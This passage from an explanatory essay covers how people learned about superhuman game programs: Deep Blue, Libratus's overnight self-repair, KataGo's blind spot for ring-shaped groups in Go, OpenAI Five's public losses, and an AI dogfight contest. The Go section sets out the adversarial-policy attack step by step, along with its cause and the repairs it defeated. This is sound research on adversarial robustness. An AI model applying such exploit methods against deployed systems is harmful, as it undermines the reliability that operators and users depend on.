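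A simpler explanation, based on the machine's log, is that the queen move looked worse once the search went deep enough. In the extract that Hyatt posted, Deep Blue ranked the queen move first for about the first half minute, with a score of 55. When it searched one step deeper, that score fell to 32 and the bishop move came out ahead with 37. Hyatt's own program, on later hardware, made the same switch in under 30 seconds. Kasparov was right that Deep Blue had found an excellent move, but wrong about how it had found it.

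Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw, because he could have kept checking Deep Blue's king indefinitely. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he could not understand how a machine could find the bishop move and then miss such an easy draw. A programmer would not have been puzzled, because the bishop move was within reach of the search and the draw was slightly beyond it. A human player's strength tends to be more even, so it was natural to think that an opponent who had played so well would not have left a way out.

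Campbell's theory, which Nate Silver popularised in *The Signal and the Noise*, is that the random move led Kasparov to overestimate Deep Blue, so he didn't look for the draw. Campbell admits he doesn't know whether this is true. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov thought the idea was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on his later play. Hyatt also rejects the theory. He thinks that Kasparov prepared poorly and that the machine was better than Kasparov expected.

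Greengard does agree that Kasparov gave the machine too much credit by the end of the second game. According to Greengard, this was because Deep Blue had avoided a trap that computers normally fell into, and Kasparov no longer knew what kind of opponent it was. Kasparov would have tried for a draw against a person, who might have miscalculated, but he assumed that a computer would not have allowed one. This explanation seems more likely than Campbell's because it ties the resignation to what had happened in the same game and fits what Kasparov wrote soon afterwards. However, Greengard's account is second-hand, and Kasparov may also have resigned because he was tired and had been losing for hours.

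In either version, Kasparov went from expecting typical computer mistakes to expecting none. Deep Blue's actual ability was between the two. In the Computer History Museum interview, Campbell advises against building a detailed model of such an opponent and suggests just playing reasonable moves. People discard most possible moves without thinking about them, and a program that searches nearly everything will sometimes find a good move among those, which makes it very hard to predict.

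### Learning chess and learning about engines

Chess programs, or engines, are now far stronger than any human player, and professionals use them mainly to analyse games and prepare openings. Bilalić and colleagues used engines to judge more than 11.6 million moves by elite players and found that the quality of play improved steadily over four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly faster in the late 1990s, when powerful PCs and the internet arrived together, so it is hard to say how much of this faster improvement was due to engines.

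The newer engines that use neural networks had not yet had a significant effect on the best players. This is surprising, because some of those players say the engines changed their game. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that he had become a very different player in style because of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both could be true, since a player can change style without making better moves on average. Carlsen may also be wrong about what changed his style.

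Studying engines has probably made elite chess players better, as it has professional Go players, but better moves don't show that a player understands the engine. A player can memorise an opening the engine recommends without knowing how it chose those moves or when it is likely to be wrong.

The Deep Blue team's handling of draws is an example of knowledge about an engine. Grandmasters know from experience that certain endings are draws even though one side has an extra pawn. Deep Blue lacked this knowledge and would have played on for hours, so the team agreed with Kasparov's side that people would decide when to accept a draw. This required the team to know some chess, and also to know that Deep Blue could score a position as winning when it was not.

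Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, studied chess played with the help of engines. People's performance in these games was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at ordinary chess. Some of the best performers may have been good at judging when to overrule the engine, which would require accurate beliefs about its weaknesses. But they could also have been better at setting up the software or dividing their time, and their results alone would not show which.

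## Poker: professionals against a program that repaired itself overnight

IBM's engineers changed Deep Blue by hand between its two matches with Kasparov, who saw little of the new version before playing it. In January 2017, four professional poker players faced Libratus, a program that changed every night, but they had much better records of their opponent's play than Kasparov had. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had built Libratus with Noam Brown, then a doctoral student. The developers wanted to test it against the best human players, who also got 20 days of intensive practice against an adaptive opponent.

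Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou specialised in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players. Each player has two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. In each of the four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise, up to all their chips.

The team played 120,000 hands, about 1,500 per person per day. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that the rules were designed to favour the humans. They could think for as long as they liked, share notes, bring in outside helpers and use any analysis software in the evenings. Every night they received a record of the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, quotes an interview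 in which Brown calls this "golden information", because a poker player normally sees only about a third of an opponent's hands.

Aupperlee (2017) reports in *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that the professionals spent hours each night searching these records for weaknesses and came back the next day with new strategies. They had good reason to try hard, because each was guaranteed only $20,000, and their share of the other $120,000 in prize money depended on how well they did against Libratus compared with their teammates.

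### The result and the daily scores

Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in play money, an average of $14.70 a hand. Brown and Sandholm give the margin as 147 milli-big-blinds per hand. The big blind, a bet that one player has to make before seeing any cards, was $100 in this match, so a milli-big-blind was 10 cents. If the two sides had been equally good, chance would have produced a result this extreme about twice in 10,000 matches (*p* = 0.0002). That calculation treats every hand as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides kept changing their strategies, but there is little doubt that Libratus was better.

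The players could learn much less from a single day's score. The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 40 milli-big-blinds per hand over the whole match. For one day's 6,000 hands, it would be about 180, which is more than Libratus's average advantage. An unchanging program with that average advantage would still have lost to the team on about one day in five.

The players won on days four and six and cut their deficit from $193,000 to $51,000, according to South China Morning Post's *The world’s best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again*. Les later said they had been "feeling really confident". Libratus then pulled away, and led by $459,154 after nine days and 49,240 hands, according to Spice and Allen (2017) in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*. It had won an average of 93 milli-big-blinds per hand up to that point, and won 185 per hand over the remaining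 hands.

We can't conclude from the scores alone that Libratus improved during the match, let alone that it became twice as good. Poker involves so much luck that a difference this large between the two parts of the match would occur about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed. The players were also getting tired and trying riskier strategies. The evidence that the program changed comes from its design.

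### How Libratus worked

Libratus had three parts. Its developers computed the first, called the blueprint strategy, before the match. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work through, so they built a smaller version that treated similar bets as the same bet and, in the later rounds, similar hands as the same hand. The program learned to play this smaller game by playing against itself. In each practice hand, it tried every action open to one of the two players and recorded how much better or worse each did than that player's average. In later hands, it chose actions with good records more often.

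Over many hands, this method approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, provided the players take turns going first. Libratus only approximated an equilibrium, so it still had weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm describe no neural network in Libratus, although Dharna and colleagues call it a neural-network-based program. It did not learn from human games.

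The second part worked during play. From the third betting round at the latest, Libratus stopped following the blueprint directly. It built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solved it while the player waited. When the player made another bet, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again using the exact amount bet. It used estimates from earlier calculations to check that a new solution would not create a weakness elsewhere in its strategy that the player could exploit.

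At this stage, Libratus also raised or lowered all its bet sizes for the rest of the hand by a random percentage of up to 8%. Instead of $1,000, it might bet $930 in one hand and $1,060 in the next. Opponents therefore constantly faced unfamiliar amounts. A player could easily have mistaken the variation for a change in strategy, but it was unrelated to the player's actions.

The third part, the self-improver, made Libratus an adaptive opponent. It dealt with the first betting round, where the program still followed the blueprint and rounded any bet size not in it to a nearby one that was. Each evening the self-improver picked three new bet sizes based on what the players had bet that day. A supercomputer calculated responses to them overnight, and Libratus added those that were ready by morning.

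### How a weakness disappeared

A simplified example shows how rounding can lose the program money. Suppose the pot is $100 and the blueprint has responses only to bets of $50 and $100. A player bluffs $80 with cards that will lose if the program calls, and there is no more betting in the hand.

The program rounds the $80 up to $100. Against a $100 bluff it should fold half the time, because the bluffer then wins $100 as often as they lose $100. But this bluff only costs $80 when it fails:

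0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $80 = +$10

The player can therefore make $10 on average with any worthless hand. The real blueprint contained many more bet sizes, so the gains would have been smaller.

That evening, the self-improver gives a score to each gap between neighbouring bet sizes. Every bet that falls in a gap adds its distance from the nearer end, measured as a fraction of the pot. An $80 bet adds 0.2, so 200 of them add 40, while 200 bets of $99 would add only 2. The self-improver then takes the two gaps with the highest scores and adds a new size inside each. If the ends of a gap are *A* and *B*, the new size is:

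(*A* + *B* + 2*AB*) / (*A* + *B* + 2)

For a gap between 0.5 and 1, this comes to 0.714 of the pot, or about $71. The next morning, $80 is closer to $71 than to $100, so the program responds as it would to a $71 bet, and folds only 41.7% of the time. The same bluff now has a different result:

0.417 × $100 − 0.583 × $80 = −$5

The player who found the trick comes back to use it again and loses $5 each time. The repair is not perfect, because the program should fold to an $80 bet 44.4% of the time and now folds slightly less often than that. A player could gain about $2 from this smaller weakness by betting $80 with a winning hand instead of a bluff.

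The score depends on how often players used a bet size and how far it was from the sizes Libratus knew, not on whether the bet made money. Sandholm was speaking loosely when he told reporters that the program patched the holes the professionals had "identified and exploited". Libratus could also repair its response to a bet that only seemed to work because the player was lucky.

A repair like this would have been hard to notice during play. In the example, the folding rate drops from 50% to about 42%. If a player made 300 of these bets on each of the two days, that drop would be only just larger than chance often produces. The professionals normally played online with a display of statistics about their opponents, but they didn't have one in Pittsburgh. "Is it folding less? We were never sure," McAulay says in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017). He remembers the players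 telling each other to carry on until they could check the hands that night, which he says cost them a lot of money.

### Repairing a strategy and modelling an opponent

Libratus mainly worked on its own strategy, although people often imagine that an adaptive opponent studies them. Many earlier poker programs did try to model an opponent and exploit that opponent's mistakes. Brown and Sandholm use a small coin game to show that, when information is hidden, a player can't work out the best strategy for one part of a game without considering the rest. The coin game can also show why modelling an opponent is risky.

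Two people play, a seller and a guesser. The seller tosses a coin and hides the result. If the coin landed heads, the seller can sell it for 50 cents. If it landed tails, the seller can pay 50 cents to get rid of it. In either case, the seller can instead keep the coin and let the guesser guess how it landed. The seller then wins $1 if the guess is wrong and loses $1 if it is right.

Suppose the guesser randomly says "tails" 75% of the time and "heads" 25%. Whether the seller keeps the coin or sells it, they make an average of 50 cents on heads and lose an average of 50 cents on tails. They therefore break even overall, and the guesser doesn't need to know anything about the seller.

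Suppose the guesser notices that this seller always sells heads and keeps tails, and so says "tails" every time. The seller then makes 50 cents on half the coins and loses $1 on the other half, so the guesser gains an average of 25 cents a coin. But exploiting the seller's pattern makes the guesser predictable too. Once the seller notices, they can keep heads and get rid of tails. They then make $1 on half the coins and lose 50 cents on the other half, so the guesser loses an average of 25 cents a coin.

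Libratus stayed close to the balanced approach, but one part of it reacted to individual players' habits. Each night it worked on three bet sizes. It chose two using the gap scores, and the third was the size the players had used most that day. It used its response to that third size only against a player who had made the same bet eight times in a row in the same situation. This had little effect, because the professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day to stop the program from working out a response. The gap repairs mattered much more, and by the end of the match they determined the strategy in about half of all hands.

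This difference affects what practice against a program can teach. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm calls the repairs universal, meaning they worked against any opponent. A fifth professional who joined on the last day would have faced the same improved program as the other four, whereas a program that modelled its opponents would have been prepared for the habits of those four.

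A player can mislead a program that models its opponents by building up a false habit and then breaking it. Against a program that repairs its gaps overnight, the player might do better to make many pointless bets of odd sizes, so that the repairs go to those sizes, and use a profitable size only occasionally. The professionals had no way of knowing this, since Sandholm did not explain the nightly repairs until after the match.

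### What the players believed

Halfway through the match, Chou said that whenever the players found a weakness, "it learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day". He was right that the program changed overnight and used the players' bets to do so. The team sensibly responded by changing their bet sizes, which made one part of the self-improver almost useless.

But Chou's statement is true only if all the weaknesses were real. Kim was more careful the day after the match, telling Aupperlee that each time the players thought they had found a hole, either Libratus patched it or they had been wrong about it all along. They were probably wrong in some cases, because they were searching thousands of hands for bets that had done well, and some of those bets would only have been lucky, like some of the tricks in the drawing game. Testing the same bets against a frozen copy of the opening-day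 version would have shown which explanation was right for each bet.

The players' boldest plan shows how hard it was to learn from a failure. After a good sixth day, they decided to re-raise with every hand they played, using a bet size they thought Libratus handled badly. Players normally re-raise when they have strong cards. The plan lost heavily, and Kim and Les said they had also been unlucky.

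The weakness may never have existed, or Libratus may have repaired it. Or the bet size may have been a good choice, but not good enough to make up for all the weak cards the professionals were playing. They may have been right to look for weaknesses in the early rounds, where the program still rounded bets. Sandholm noticed that they became more aggressive there as the match went on, presumably to avoid the later rounds, where Libratus was strongest. But the first round was also where the self-improver worked.

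Some of the players thought Libratus was playing completely differently against each of them, and others thought it was adapting to their style while they played. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* says both theories were wrong, and adds that many people watching also assumed Libratus was working out how to counter each player. The article is right about the players' theories, except that the rule about eight identical bets could have led Libratus to treat a very repetitive player differently. The theories are understandable because Libratus chose at random between many bet sizes and then added noise, so two players in similar situations would often have seen it do different things.

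Partway through, Kim said he felt as if he were playing someone who was cheating, "like it could see my cards", though he made clear he wasn't accusing it. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said the program never used its opponents' cards, even when they were revealed. A balanced strategy could still have given Kim this impression, because it is designed to leave opponents with difficult decisions whatever they hold.

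SiliconANGLE (2017) mentioned speculation during the match that the developers were changing Libratus themselves. Allen, in *AI Wipes the Floor with Four Poker Pros*, later attributed the claim to the players and reported that the team denied it. The claim is unproved, because these sources are weak and the self-improver can explain overnight changes without anyone rewriting the strategy by hand. But the suspicion wasn't unreasonable, since a player who sees only the bets can't tell whether an algorithm or an engineer has changed the program. IBM's engineers had fixed Deep Blue during a match. Las Vegas Sun reports that two years after Libratus, researchers modified and retrained its successor, Pluribus, after professionals told them about holes in its play.

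Chou also called Libratus "a tougher version of us". That describes its results better than its way of playing, because Libratus had developed its strategy without human examples and made bets that the professionals had thought were mistakes.

### How an earlier win misled people

Les and Kim had also played in a 2015 match at the same casino, when a team of professionals beat Claudico, Sandholm's previous program. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that the poker world concluded from this that programs were still far from being a threat. The 2017 result shocked people, and some told the developers they hadn't believed anyone could beat top players by so much.

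Evidence from the time supports Brown's recollection, although he was speaking years later and, as a developer, had some reason to emphasise how surprised everyone was. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*, he says betting sites had made Libratus a 4:1 underdog. Chou admitted during the match that the players had underestimated it. The size of the win also surprised the developers, so experience of playing against Claudico was not the only reason people misjudged Libratus.

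The 2015 result was good evidence that professionals could beat Claudico, but weak evidence of how soon a better program would arrive. According to Communications of the ACM, Sandholm's team scrapped Claudico after the loss and started again. The new program came only 20 months later. Experts had made a similar mistake before Kasparov's rematch with Deep Blue, when they expected the new version to have the old one's weaknesses.

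### What the players kept

The clearest lasting lesson was about overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Good players had tended to avoid them because bad players made them for no reason. Sandholm and Brown say that people usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot.

The arithmetic shows why they can work. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and Libratus bets $1,000. Its opponent has a hand that will beat a bluff but lose to anything else. Calling wins $1,100 if Libratus is bluffing and loses $1,000 if it isn't. If Libratus bluffs 47.6% of the time, these cancel out:

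0.476 × $1,100 − 0.524 × $1,000 ≈ 0

The opponent then does equally well by calling or folding. With a bet of $100, by the same calculation, Libratus can bluff only a third of the time. An overbet therefore lets a player bluff more often, provided they have enough strong hands to balance the bluffs. A player who overbets only as a bluff, or only with strong hands, soon becomes easy to beat.

Brown remembers the professionals saying after the match that they would use more overbets, and says overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games. Other parts of Libratus's strategy were harder to copy. Kim thought it mixed perhaps 10 or 15 bet sizes where a person would use one or two, and that this would be far too complicated for a human to do correctly. The players told Aupperlee they doubted they could use its seemingly random style in tournaments.

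Les expected the match to make him a better player, and said that every human opponent would now seem easy. He may well have been right, but he was making a prediction soon after the match, not comparing his results before and after it. Brown also says that professionals now routinely train with bots, so other programs may have done as much as Libratus to make overbets popular.

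## Go: a weakness that years of practice did not reveal

Go players have had superhuman programs on their own computers for most of the past decade, and professionals train with them daily. This has changed how they play, just as facing Libratus led poker players to take up overbets. But in years of practice, Go players missed a weakness that lets a skilled person beat top programs almost every time.

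In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other.

### What players gained

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Strong programs that anyone could download soon followed, including Leela Zero and, in 2019, KataGo, which learns by self-play and became the strongest of them.

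Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals since 1950. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and novelty became associated with better play. Because a program judged the moves, some of the improvement may only mean that players now choose moves as a program would. But such programs beat everyone in ordinary games, so their choices are a reasonable standard for ordinary play.

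In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of a position, then added a stone at random and recorded which predictions changed together. They linked the groups of stones and contested areas whose predictions changed together, giving stronger links to those closer to each other. They then summarized the whole network with one number, the largest eigenvalue of its table of links, which they called tension. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights at once.

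Tension in professional games stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and settled above its old level. It is now close to the tension in Leela Zero's games. But players have not fully mastered tense positions. Their error rate climbs through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

The rise therefore began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the whole change to learning from machines, noting that the first programs to use modern search methods, such as Crazy Stone, appeared shortly before 2008. That is plausible for the years after 2016. But the programs of 2008 were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them, so something else may have started the trend. The study also has no comparison group like the Soviet chess players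 who couldn't buy computers, so it can't separate AlphaGo's effect from a change already under way.

The researchers argue that general improvement can't explain the rise in tension, because tension falls as amateurs get better. This argument is fairly weak. Beginners' games are tense because beginners fight clumsily at close quarters, and we can't infer much from the loss of that habit about what happens when a professional improves.

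### The ring

Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are in danger.

The weakness concerns cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a ring, usually with enemy stones inside. An opponent captures a ring like any other group, by filling every empty point next to it, inside and out. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found that KataGo often rates a ring as safe just before losing it.

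The attack has three steps. First, the attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it, creating the ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. Finally, the attacker makes the ring's capture certain before KataGo defends. The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In one game the researchers analysed, the attack began on move 20, and at move 74 the attacker started closing in. KataGo could still have saved its ring at move 189, with a move that a person who had played for only a few months might have found. In most such games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

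David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested why this happens. A neural network like KataGo's passes information from point to point across the board, and it judges how many liberties a group has by combining information along the group. If the group forms a ring, the information can return to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. If it counts a ring's three remaining liberties twice, it gets six, and a group with six liberties can usually be defended in time.

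Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This broke the ring but left the score, the danger to each group and the best moves almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, although it doesn't establish that the network counts liberties twice.

### How researchers found the weakness

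The researchers found the ring by training an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could use each copy's network to predict the replies to its moves.

The first adversary won in a different way, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which learned to use the ring. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

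KataGo looks ahead before each move, and programmers measure how far by the number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits, and that at 4,096 it is much stronger than the best human players. These were the second adversary's results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
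| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but a search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had made its losing move, and it still chose a losing move every time.

The adversary beat KataGo, a program that beats every professional, but it is a poor Go player. The researchers let the public play it online for a month. It lost to amateurs, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about the level of a novice. Beating KataGo is therefore not enough to show that a player is good at Go.

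Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot on the KGS Go server. Because the sample is only 15 games, Pelrine's true win rate could be as low as about 68%, but that is still far higher than the rate for the best professionals, who almost never beat such programs.

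Pelrine then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

People also used the ring successfully against more programs than the adversary did. The adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, because it kept predicting the replies KataGo would have made. Once the method was public, other people used it to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. There are no win rates for these human games to compare with the adversary's. But Pelrine and the others had learned something general about how Go programs fail, so they could adjust when a new opponent replied differently.

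### Had anyone noticed?

KataGo had been available for about three years, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited the ring. They hadn't known about it themselves until their adversary used it.

In a list of the known failures of Go programs, which draws on discussions with Wu, the researchers say it was "not known that this weakness could be consistently exploited". So a developer or player may already have seen a program misjudge a ring and treated it as a curiosity.

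People had found other weaknesses. Programs often got ladders wrong. In a ladder, often the first tactic that beginners learn, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side. Wu fixed this by giving KataGo a separate calculation for ladders. Programs also miscounted the liberties of some very large groups and made mistakes in a few complicated openings, and Wu dealt with those problems in KataGo too.

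Players had many chances to see programs misread ladders, which are a routine part of the game, but rings are very rare in normal play. The attack also starts with moves that look bad. In the game described above, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10, and a serious player would have regretted the opening moves that led to this and not tried them again. Players who reviewed such a game with KataGo would also have seen those moves rated as bad, because KataGo had the blind spot.

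Self-play has a similar limitation. A program that plays against copies of itself rarely meets rings, and when it does, its opponent misjudges them in the same way.

### What a long run of wins can prove

Suppose a program has won all *n* of its games, and let *p* be its true chance of losing any one of them. The chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

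(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

After the program has played 3,000 games without a loss, we can be 95% confident that it loses no more than about 0.1% of games. This is much better evidence than most trainees have about an opponent, but the estimate depends on two assumptions.

The 0.1% upper limit on the failure rate assumes, among other things, that the games are independent. Suppose 30 people play 100 games each, every person keeps to one style, and each style either always triggers the failure or never does. The 3,000 games then amount to only 30 independent trials, which raises the upper limit to 10%.

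The other assumption is that future games will resemble past ones. Suppose that a ring forms in one ordinary game in 10,000, and that the program loses 95% of the games where it does. If it has no other weakness, its overall rate of losing is:

0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.000095, or about 0.01%

The chance of seeing no such loss in 3,000 games is about 75%, so most groups of players with that much practice would never see the failure. The limit of 0.1% would also be correct for ordinary games. But an opponent who knows about the ring might be able to create one in 90% of games:

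0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86%

The two calculations use the same program and differ only in the opponent's behaviour. The rule's limit applies to the kind of play in the sample, and someone looking for a failure plays differently.

With these invented figures, people would need to play about 31,500 ordinary games to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss to a ring. They have very probably played more than that against KataGo, so a few may have won this way by accident, but they would not have known from a single strange win that they could do it again.

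Another program, OpenAI Five, lost a small share of its games when many people tried to beat it. It played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and had learned mainly by self-play. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the program lost 42 of them, or about 0.6%.

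Those 42 losses were to 29 teams, so 13 of the wins went to teams that had already won once. If every team had played the average of 2.3 games and won only by luck, even one repeat win would have been unlikely. Some teams played far more games than the average and some were better, so the repeat wins alone don't prove that anyone had an exploit. But a few teams did find ways of winning that they could use again, so the 0.6% average was a poor estimate of their chance of winning the next game.

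The other 3,164 teams never won, and most of their members could reasonably have concluded that the program was unbeatable. Individually, these teams had learned no more about its weaknesses than Go players had about KataGo's. The event revealed weaknesses because thousands of teams tried to win in different ways, and those who found something that worked could repeat it. Go players, by contrast, mostly used KataGo to learn better moves. The ring was also harder to find by trial and error, because it takes many unpromising moves to set up.

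The public games also don't show how well a more determined opponent could do against OpenAI Five, because nobody in the event trained an adversary against it for months, the way Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

### Repairs that did not hold

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about one self-play game in 1,250 started from a position with a ring. Wu chose the positions by hand, many of them from the adversary's games. By May 2023 the new training had worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 400 games against a new version of KataGo at 1,600 visits.

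The researchers then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as before, and it started winning again. It still used a ring, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions against new adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind both studies, reports one further result in its summary, *Beyond the Board*.

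| KataGo version | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Each version faced a different adversary, so the increase from 27% to 56% does not mean that KataGo had got worse. The repairs helped, because the original adversary had won 72% of games against the unrepaired KataGo searching with ten million visits, while the new adversaries won less often against repaired versions that searched far less. But someone prepared to train a new adversary could still beat a superhuman program more than half the time.

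Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in nearly every game, but lost 42% of its games to the last adversary at 65,536 visits. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the final version, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

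For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the weakness came only from passing information between neighbouring points, this program should not have had it. But it lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a more likely cause.

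One adversary exploited a new weakness that had nothing to do with rings. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason, in a position where the rules then stopped that version from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play, but it did less well against deeper search.

Each version of KataGo is a fixed opponent, since it doesn't learn from the person it is playing. But KataGo has adapted over several years, because Wu has trained later versions on positions from the adversaries' games and on others that online players found. Players who had memorised the original attack would have found that it stopped working in 2023, but the more general belief that KataGo misjudges rings stayed true at least until May 2024, much as the horizon effect outlasted particular anti-computer tricks in chess. Pelrine could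 still carry out several of the new attacks by hand. People find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on some of them did not carry over well to the rest.

### A champion's win in 2026

The latest of these tests used the May 2024 version of KataGo, which has continued training since then, so we can't tell from the win rates above how vulnerable it is now. In a different kind of test in Seoul in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start and beat KataGo two games to one.

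Shin Jin-seo lost the first game badly after an early move he had not expected, according to Kang (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, a report in a Korean technology newspaper. According to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he changed his plan for the second game and chose a long, complicated opening that settled much of the board early, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. Some programs used to play this opening, the Flying Dagger, badly, but Wu had already trained KataGo on many of its variations. The newspaper presents Shin's choice as a way of protecting a lead, not as an exploit, and its account of the game mentions no ring.

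The conditions also favoured Shin Jin-seo. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The newspaper estimates that his two extra stones were worth about 17 points. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so after subtracting the value of the stones, KataGo outscored him by roughly 12.5 and 5.5 points.

Shin Jin-seo judged the result in much the same way. Kim (2026) interviewed him for the newspaper Busan Ilbo in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*. Shin said he did not think he had won, but he had gained confidence that people could narrow the gap. He said that games without a head start were still too hard, and that players should try to understand AI and not just imitate it.

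PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that he was the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it without a head start at least three years earlier by using the ring.

Yangcheng Evening News also reports that when a program starts a fight or leaves an endangered group undefended, strong players are almost certain that it has an answer ready, so they avoid fights and try to hold on to whatever lead they have. This caution is usually sensible against KataGo, but it would have kept them from discovering the ring. In the games that Wang and colleagues recorded, KataGo left an endangered group undefended and had no answer.

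## Air combat: what pilots concluded from simulated dogfights

Fighter pilots have had much less practice against opponents that use machine learning than Go players, who can download KataGo and test it for as long as they like. Air forces also publish little about how that practice went. In the best-documented contest, which lasted about ten minutes in August 2020, an AI agent called Falco beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger in all five simulated dogfights. Falco was built by Heron Systems, a small American company. Ten months later, China's military newspaper reported that a pilot had beaten a simulator opponent, which then used the pilot's own tactic to win. Falco was a fixed opponent, while the Chinese one supposedly adapted, so the two pilots had different things to learn.

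### How Heron trained Falco

The contest was the finale of the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up to see whether AI could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the event, and *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes it from the organisers' side. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s, first against the laboratory's own agents and then against each other.

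Heron used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for those that work well. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article written after the contest, Falco trained for about five weeks on at least four billion examples. Its opponents were a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, credits this variety for Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met. Falco didn't win every fight, though, and Lockheed Martin's agent scored four kills to Falco's 16 in the final between AI agents.

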